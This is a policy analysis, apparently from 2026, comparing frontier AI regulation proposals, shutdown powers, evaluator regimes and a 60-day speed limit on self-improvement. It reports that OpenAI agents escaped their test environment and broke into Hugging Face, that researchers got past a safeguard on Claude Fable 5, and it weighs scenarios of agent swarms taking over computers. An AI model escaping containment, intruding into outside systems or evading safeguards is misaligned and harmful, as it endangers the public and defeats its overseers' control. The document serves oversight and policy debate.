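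Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency. Lawmakers could require it to seek each remedy in court, with temporary orders available if a catastrophe was imminent. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, so that it could object to an evaluator's qualifications or access but could not overrule a competent evaluator who was wrong. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

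Under this system, a developer would not need permission to release a model. The evaluator reviews a risk report every six months, so a company could release a new model between two reviews with only its own account of the tests. The agency would often act after a release, or stop the next one. Acting this late could still prevent most of the harm from a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack, but it would be of little use against a model that had already escaped its developer's control.

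Amodei accepts that governments may need tougher measures, perhaps soon, if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft. He argues against adopting those measures now, so that we don't "get ahead of ourselves." To a pessimist, this will resemble his earlier argument about disclosure, which by his own account left policy at least a year behind the technology.

OpenAI's blueprint would require testing before a release, which Anthropic's framework does not clearly do. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models once it had enough staff and expertise. It would recommend safeguards, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model against CAISI's advice. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer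 could release the model without a completed evaluation.

Khan, who analysed the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that this rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. She would prefer a short extension over automatic permission. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. But OpenAI relies on publicity before a disaster and legal liability afterwards, and she points out that neither would prevent a catastrophic release.

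The blueprint was still more than some observers had expected from OpenAI, and Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* includes the verdict that it "exceeds expectations a lot". The blueprint rejects blanket protection from liability, two months after OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers who published a safety plan. It also gives a lot of attention to recursive self-improvement, and would have certified outside assessors regularly examine how far a company had automated its own research and how it used powerful models internally. Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure this. OpenAI would have CAISI develop one with the companies, which could give the companies a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous.

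In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of its funding. The body would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangerous knowledge, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. It would at first draw on the labs' expertise and later write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

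Under Hassabis's plan, companies could at first choose whether to submit a model for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. This would amount to a licence for release, the closest of the three plans to what Altman requested in 2023. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger were serious enough. But he sets no date for the compulsory stage and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough. If that decision needed the companies' agreement, the voluntary stage could go on for years.

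TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI responded warmly within a day or so. Altman's support was a little surprising, since his company had just ruled out the power to refuse a release, which the later stage would create. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, was less impressed by the early stage, saying that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He noted that the international bodies overseeing banks had worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

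| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests? | CAISI, with certified private assessors for regular checks | The developer and an independent evaluator, or possibly a government agency | An industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies |
| Who decides on release? | The developer | The developer, unless the agency or a court steps in | The developer at first, then the standards body |
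| Must approval come first? | No, although a test normally must | No | Only in the later stage, for the US market |
| Does it cover internal use? | Outside assessors examine it, but nobody can stop it | Reports and evaluations cover it, but it is unclear whether the agency could restrict it | No specific duties |

None of the plans would require permission to train a model, so a company could still use a dangerous system privately to design the next one. OpenAI's assessors or Anthropic's evaluator might notice, but CAISI would have no power to intervene. Anthropic's framework sometimes calls internal use "internal deployment", so the power it proposes to restrict "already-deployed models" might cover such a system. Anyone worried about recursive self-improvement would want the law to cover internal use explicitly.

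### The government turns off Claude Fable 5

Two days after Amodei asked for a government power to block models, the US government used such a power against Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released only days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Its older models stayed available.

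The dispute began when researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's account in TechCentral, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker models from other companies could do the same. It also complained that it had not received a detailed written justification, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

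Congress had not passed a law for blocking dangerous models, so the department used its authority over exports. The law firm describes this as the first known use of this kind. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic could legally have kept serving Americans if it had found a reliable way to identify them.

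In its response, which EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company announced on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. The company said the negotiations had followed no rules or established procedure.

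Anthropic deserves credit for keeping this position after losing sales of its best models for more than two weeks. But the process it wanted would also have protected it better than export law did. Under Anthropic's own framework, the government might have been unable to act. The Amazon researchers' discovery would have mattered only if Anthropic or its appointed evaluator had concluded that Fable 5 posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic considered the problem minor.

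A pessimist could draw some encouragement from how quickly the government acted. The order also applied inside Anthropic, barring its foreign employees from using the models. None of the three plans clearly provides for restrictions on internal use. Export law is still a poor substitute for a safety regulator because it depends on a user's nationality. An AI company with only American staff and customers could have carried on with the same model. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that officials could now use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient". Officials could also withdraw an order for political reasons while a model was still dangerous.

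Officials improvised again later that summer over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios. Hassabis's plan came out soon afterwards, and TechCentral suggests that the industry supported it partly to avoid another sudden shutdown. But the White House did not want a formal regulator. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the US medicines regulator.

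### Who tested Claude Mythos 5.1?

American testing remained voluntary under an executive order that Trump signed at the start of June. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, also depended on companies' cooperation. It had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release but did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Similar organisations in the United States got access, so outsiders may well have examined the model. OpenAI gave the British institute GPT-6 Astra before releasing the model the same week.

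Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly. It declined to comment when the story broke (Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*). A week earlier, it had said it was working with the US government to give more partners at home and abroad access as soon as possible. The institute later wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had the model (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Both statements are consistent with some British officials' suspicion that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back.

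Later reports made that more likely. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) cites Politico as reporting that the companies did not object.

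LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* goes further and says the American request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The dates don't quite support this. The request Politico described concerned models launched on 22 September, three weeks after Mythos 5.1. There may have been an earlier request, but if the policy covered every frontier model, it is hard to see why OpenAI could share GPT-6 Astra. Officials might have treated Anthropic differently because of the June dispute, or Anthropic might have been more careful than it needed to be. Two of its models had just been caught by export controls, so it had good reason not to send a stronger one abroad without approval.

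The White House dropped its objection in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). LBC reported that this followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

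This is a problem for the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, and for any system that lets developers choose their testers. Mondaq treats the Mythos 5.1 decision as evidence of the limits of Britain's voluntary approach, and reports that OpenAI had recently called for AI-specific British rules with a central role for the institute. A British law could require testing before a model went on sale in Britain, but it would not help much with a model that the developer released only in the United States or never released.

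The next American measure was also voluntary. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was not legally binding. The companies agreed to use internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for compulsory outside checks in June, so the accord required less of them than the laws they said they wanted. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), but Congress had not passed a law requiring this.

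Anthropic's framework was stricter than OpenAI's blueprint on blocking releases, but unlike Hassabis's plan, it would not eventually require approval before release. Anthropic gets some credit for accepting a burden on itself, because it still supported a blocking power after the Fable 5 shutdown, although a statute with its proposed safeguards would have been easier for it to accept than another export order. A power to block releases would be a real step towards halting AI development, but all three plans would let companies keep training models.

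## Did Anthropic's 2026 draft bill weaken the rules already on offer?

Anthropic's draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House, on the points that matter most to a pessimist. It would have given the federal government less power to stop a dangerous model and taken more power away from the states. It was stronger than Anthropic's own June framework in a couple of places.

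Politico reported on the draft on 16 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices that wanted to see the framework as a bill. A copy soon spread online, and several people who work on AI law read it over the weekend.

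### What the draft contains

The draft would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents. On which developers are covered, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points to the June framework, whose financial threshold is $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. If the draft uses the same test, more companies would need a continuing outside evaluator than under the FRONTIER Act, which requires continuous assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

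The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each company and its models. A company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

To suspend the model, the department would then have to ask a judge of the federal District Court in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

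The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same three areas Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, the draft went further and appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to prevent an imminent catastrophe.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) | State frontier laws |
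| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets safety standards? | Mostly developers and evaluators | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year | Commerce has almost no power to write rules | Mostly developers |
| Who checks the evaluators? | Government ratings, as one option | Commerce licenses those who assess the largest developers | Commerce registers them but does not license them | Illinois requires independent auditors from 2028 |
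| How soon must a developer report an incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | Apparently later than the strictest states require | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Who can stop a model? | An agency or a court, depending on the option | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Nobody under these laws, though state courts have general powers |
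| On what grounds? | A significant risk of catastrophe, or missing reports and evaluations | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk from one of three sources | None in these laws |
| Does the power cover internal use? | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |

### Who could stop a model, and how quickly?

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect when the developer received it. The Secretary would normally first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if there was no time.

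A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. The developer could not go to court until the order was final, except to raise constitutional claims. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

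Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape it by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before a model could be suspended. According to Calvin, quoted by thezvi, the head of the agency would have to show in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give the agency's view no deference. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer and others, but Calvin found no matching requirement to consider the reasons for suspending the model.

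Courts can issue emergency orders within hours, so the burden of proof is a bigger obstacle than delay. A company can nearly always offer an alternative to suspension, such as a new filter or a smaller group of users, and it knows far more than the government about whether the alternative would work. Nate Soares of MIRI concluded that the draft would make it even harder for a court to restrict an AI "that threatens all humanity".

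The ban on action by other agencies, which news reports also emphasized, does not make the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under that act, the Secretary's emergency orders are the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Standards and auditors

The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Officials could later tighten them, for example after an accident, without waiting for Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes this power as "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. That is odd, because Anthropic said in its endorsement of SB 53 that regulators should be able to update the rules, and Amodei has complained that legislatures are slow to do so.

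Bullock was also surprised that evaluators would not need a licence. He expects unlicensed evaluators to compete for the labs' business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would also have developers hire their own assessors, but to get a licence, an assessor would have to prove to Commerce that it was independent of the industry and show how it planned to test a company's safeguards. It could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it had approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate.

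The FRONTIER Act's audits also have weaknesses. The assessor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer could claim enormous benefits. A company would have to explain how it would respond to the assessor's recommendations, but it would be fined for a missing or misleading explanation, not for refusing to make the changes. The Commerce Department might be able to close this gap through its rules. Licensed assessors would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

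Bullock thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act by specifying that companies employ auditors continuously and by giving the auditors better access to information. The first improvement is small for the biggest developers, since the FRONTIER Act already requires "ongoing assessment" of them. But he thinks the access clause still has problems under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

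### How the bills would have handled the Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 20 July, the company concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

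Neither bill's shutdown power could have prevented the breach, because OpenAI did not know it was responsible until more than a week after the breach began. The bills would have affected what happened next.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours, or by about 23 July. Officials could then have ordered an immediate outside assessment of the company. If OpenAI's regular assessor had concluded that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held, the assessor would have had seven days to send the government a new report with recommended corrections. State attorneys general who had signed up for incident reports would have received OpenAI's report.

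Cimino and thezvi disagree about whether Anthropic's draft would have required OpenAI to report the breach. Cimino says the draft requires a developer to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which is what happened here. In his reply, thezvi says the breach would not have triggered anything without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Cimino is probably right about reporting, since his team circulated the text and thezvi had not had time to read it when he first wrote about it.

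If Cimino is right, the draft is better than both SB 53, which did not require a report, and the June framework, in which Anthropic counted a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. But OpenAI might have had more than 72 hours to report. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, says the draft is weaker than some state laws on reporting deadlines, among other things. The draft's 72-hour limit applies to evaluators and starts only when they finish an assessment. If an assessment took three weeks, the evaluator might not tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger for 24 days.

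The department might also have wanted OpenAI to stop using the models internally. Under either bill, it would have had to argue that models capable of this attack could soon cause a much worse one. The breach did little damage, but that would not have settled the matter, because the threshold concerns the harm a model might do next.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have suspended the models on a preliminary judgement while officials investigated. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would first have had to persuade a judge that nothing short of a suspension would work. OpenAI's lawyers could have replied that the company had already moved to contain the agents. The judge would probably have accepted this unless the government had good evidence that the containment was failing, and much of that evidence would have come from an evaluator OpenAI had chosen. The Secretary might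 also have accepted OpenAI's precautions, but could have checked them while the models stayed switched off.

### What the critics said and how Anthropic replied

Ketan Ramakrishnan, the legal scholar who argued alongside Dean Ball for regulating AI companies instead of individual models, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Calvin thought it had some sensible parts but would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Bullock found it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, but said that a bill proposed after the summer's incidents should go further than the FRONTIER Act, not retreat from it.

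thezvi was angrier about the timing than about the drafting. Congress was away until after the November elections, and the outgoing members would then have a few weeks to pass laws before the new Congress met. He accused Anthropic of using the Republicans' last weeks in control to trade important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement. By then, other politicians were asking for stricter rules. Semafor reported in September that Khanna wanted the government to certify new models and create criminal penalties for AI companies.

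Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new. He then answered four criticisms.

He said Congress should override state law only with "a very strong federal standard", and that national rules made most sense for public disclosure and incident reporting. The draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers and would preserve their common law on liability, under which victims can sue for damages. He promised to reword the draft to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's capacity to shut a model down.

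This did not fully answer Calvin's worry that courts would lose the power to act before anyone was hurt. Under the wording Cimino described, a state might be able to require an off switch but not to order its use. According to thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI had already asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards. They also wanted to stop the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it could ensure that the models would be aligned with human values.

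Calvin's claim that the draft is worse than existing law depends largely on how courts treat requests like these. The states would lose little if judges would refuse them anyway. But if some judge would grant one, the draft could remove the country's closest thing to a legal power to halt frontier development. Section 9(b) would apparently leave that power in place.

Bores argued that the draft should not have overridden state law, because it was weaker than the framework and so failed Anthropic's own June test for preemption. The draft would also have overridden the kind of state rules that Anthropic supported. The company backed a Massachusetts bill with independent evaluations every four months, while OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

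Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking models to how governments handle urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He wanted a meaningful legal standard to prevent abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. thezvi replied that a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent, so officials should be able to take a model down first and argue later. He added that even workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notice. Cimino said he would keep talking but did not promise to lower the burden of proof.

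Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government could do nothing about a model that might kill only a few people, and that the threshold left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures as California's SB 53, so Anthropic did not weaken the threshold already on offer. But California uses those figures to decide which risks a company must plan for, while both federal proposals use them to limit when anyone can stop a model.

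The draft covers fewer kinds of harm than the House bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as extortion and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Neither bill treats automated AI research as a reason to stop a model, although Anthropic's June framework listed it as one of four main dangers.

A pessimist has more reason to worry about the word "imminent" than about the figure of 50 people. A model that could kill everyone easily meets the 50-person threshold, but officials might still have no proof that the danger was imminent.

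Finally, Cimino said that Anthropic had updated its proposal after the summer, citing the new reporting duty and a court's power to halt a lab's internal use of a dangerous model. This power was clearer than in the June framework, and thezvi called it "a big improvement", but the FRONTIER Act already let the Secretary halt such use. Cimino also said that Anthropic was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop companies from shopping for lenient evaluators.

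### Was Anthropic afraid of an arbitrary shutdown?

Bullock suggested a sympathetic explanation for why the draft is weakest on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Those are the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse, so someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit them. The journalist Kelsey Piper, less sympathetically, thought Anthropic was "terrified" that the executive branch could make it stop on short notice.

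Anthropic had good reason to be afraid after its ban from the Pentagon in February and the Fable 5 shutdown in June. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the deal on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which summarises a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power and pushed for more public disclosure of risks. This position fits the explanation that Anthropic acted out of fear, though less well if a judge would have had to approve each injunction.

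Anthropic suggested court approval in its framework two days before the government acted against Claude Fable 5, so the June shutdown can't have been the original reason for involving a court. The Pentagon dispute came earlier and could have been the reason.

Fear that the executive would abuse its power could explain why the draft makes the department go to a judge, why the judge owes the department no deference, and why the department can write so few rules. It does not explain the limits on state courts, which the president does not control. It also doesn't explain why the government would have to rule out every alternative, since an independent judge already protects a company from a vindictive official. Congress could guard against abuse while weakening the department less, by letting it stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval to continue.

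The treatment of export controls also fits this explanation poorly. Cimino said the court procedure would not replace them, so the Commerce Department could apparently repeat its June order. The FRONTIER Act would protect Anthropic better. If officials restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk without using the Act's emergency procedure, the developer could sue and the restriction would be unenforceable. Officials might avoid this by giving another reason, but a company worried mainly about a second Fable 5 order would have had good reason to copy the clause.

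Fear of the executive therefore plausibly explains much of the draft's federal half, but not its treatment of the states. Cimino attributed that treatment to some members of Congress being reluctant to pass any AI safety law that did not also limit regulation. Their reluctance was a real constraint in a Republican Congress, but a weaker one after Democrats won both houses in November.

### Did Anthropic publish a revised bill?

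Cimino promised to update the preemption language but gave no date. On 5 November, Baker Botts was still describing "an early, private draft" with the original terms, so apparently no revised text was public by then. Trahan's outline later that month would let stricter state laws survive, and on 30 November Amodei accepted a federal floor. If Anthropic adds that floor to its own bill, it will answer much of the criticism about the states, though it would still need to make the court's standard easier to meet.

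The draft does poorly on direction because it asked for weaker enforcement than a bill already in Congress, although no rival lab had offered a better draft. Anthropic accepted some burdens, including outside evaluators and incident reports, but kept the most burdensome power hard to use. On reach, a court's power over internal use would help a future halt, but the apparent ban on state orders to suspend a model would hinder one.

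## Do the labs support pauses, compute caps or limits on self-improving AI?

Anthropic wants laws that slow frontier AI down, but no leading lab wants laws that halt it or cap the computation used for it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed making companies wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and letting officials block training when safeguards fall behind. A few hours later, OpenAI published an essay that also called for limits, but it wants the labs to agree on them among themselves.

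People often use "slowing down" to mean different things. In a voluntary delay, a company postpones some work and can resume it at any time. A conditional pause lasts until the developer meets stated conditions, so it matters a lot who judges whether they have been met. A speed limit lets development continue but restricts how quickly one generation of models can help produce the next. A compute cap limits how much computation a company may use, regardless of what the resulting model can do.

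### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pause pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not pause. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could later agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year", with the backing of an international authority that would inspect systems and restrict their deployment. OpenAI didn't propose a rate, and it thought existing rules were about right for the models of the day.

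Anthropic made a more specific promise that September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause training or delay release if it became able to build more powerful models before it could follow the safety procedures it had set for them. This commitment was self-imposed and did not depend on what anyone else did.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old condition concerned only Anthropic's own safeguards. The new one also depends on its rivals' progress, and the leading labs are usually close together. The change follows from the first premise of the lesser-evil case, that others will build the technology anyway. But a pessimist who backed Anthropic because of the promise can no longer rely on it in a close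 race.

Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The 2023 policy at least tied the decision to specific tests and safeguards.

### Why Amodei decided to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace of AI development and linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. He gave two reasons for changing his position. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build the next ones. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar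 but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators (outsiders with continuing, roughly employee-like access) a view of its safety practices and training methods.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
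3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also made clear that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of that time. Current models are worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

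This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a government could have used a pause in 2023 for other things, such as registering chips or negotiating with China. Amodei himself says more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing", and people did not need a more capable model to start deliberating.

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, all agreed within hours, Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*. Two days after the essay, Altman wrote that pacing would be worthwhile despite its downsides but that "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any large round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expected to make a model much more capable. He welcomed a federal framework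 but did not think the labs needed to wait for one.

### The five principles of 30 November

Eleven weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out "an early outline" of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. He now thought voluntary measures were not enough, because only a law could make every company comply. The outline has five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or began using one internally, as well as before releasing it. It would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
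2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly employee-like access, much as banks admit supervisors.
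4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security standards that go with each. It could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

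Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that existing liability law would still apply, so a company that followed the new rules could have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness.

The fifth principle goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have required the government to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile commentary, notes that the fifth principle would let an agency block models that posed no imminent risk. The second principle also calls for an administrative process instead of a court order, though Amodei wants clear rules to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

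Pessimists should want the fifth principle most. Suppose the agency set a threshold just below superintelligence and required proof that any model above it had the goals its makers intended. If alignment turned out to be unsolvable, no company could produce that proof, so none could lawfully train such a model. The rule would then work as a halt, even though Congress had never voted for one. But it would achieve very little if the agency set high thresholds and low standards, or accepted a company's word that its safeguards worked.

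Anthropic has not published a bill containing these principles, so its October draft is still the better evidence of what it would accept in a statute.

### What a 60-day wait would do

Suppose a lab trains a significantly better model every six months, or about 180 days. Its researchers can now use each new model immediately to help design the next. If they had to wait 60 days, they would have to use the previous model for the first third of the cycle, or for the first half if the wait were 90 days.

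If research stopped completely during the wait, the six-month cycle would become eight or nine months. But it would not stop, because the researchers would still have the previous model. The time lost depends on how much faster they work with the new one. If the new model makes them *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days:

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast | Delay if research stops during the wait |
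| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 5 days | 7 days | 14 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |

A 60-day wait would therefore turn a six-month cycle into one of about seven months if the new model doubled the speed of research. Doubling is probably too high an estimate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, and the waiting period would remove only the extra help from the newest model.

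The wait would have a larger proportional effect if AI shortened the cycle. In the example where the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait makes a 180-day cycle about 17% longer and a 60-day cycle 50% longer. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor, because it would delay companies relatively little while progress was slow and more as self-improvement sped up.

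The delays would also add up over several generations of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the rule through a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI might advance. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These middle estimates are very uncertain, and they don't independently confirm each other because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

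Lifland also assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, both of which favour the rule. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many modest upgrades to its own researchers, each too small to count. The law would need to compare each upgrade with the last model that had completed a wait, so that small gains were counted together.

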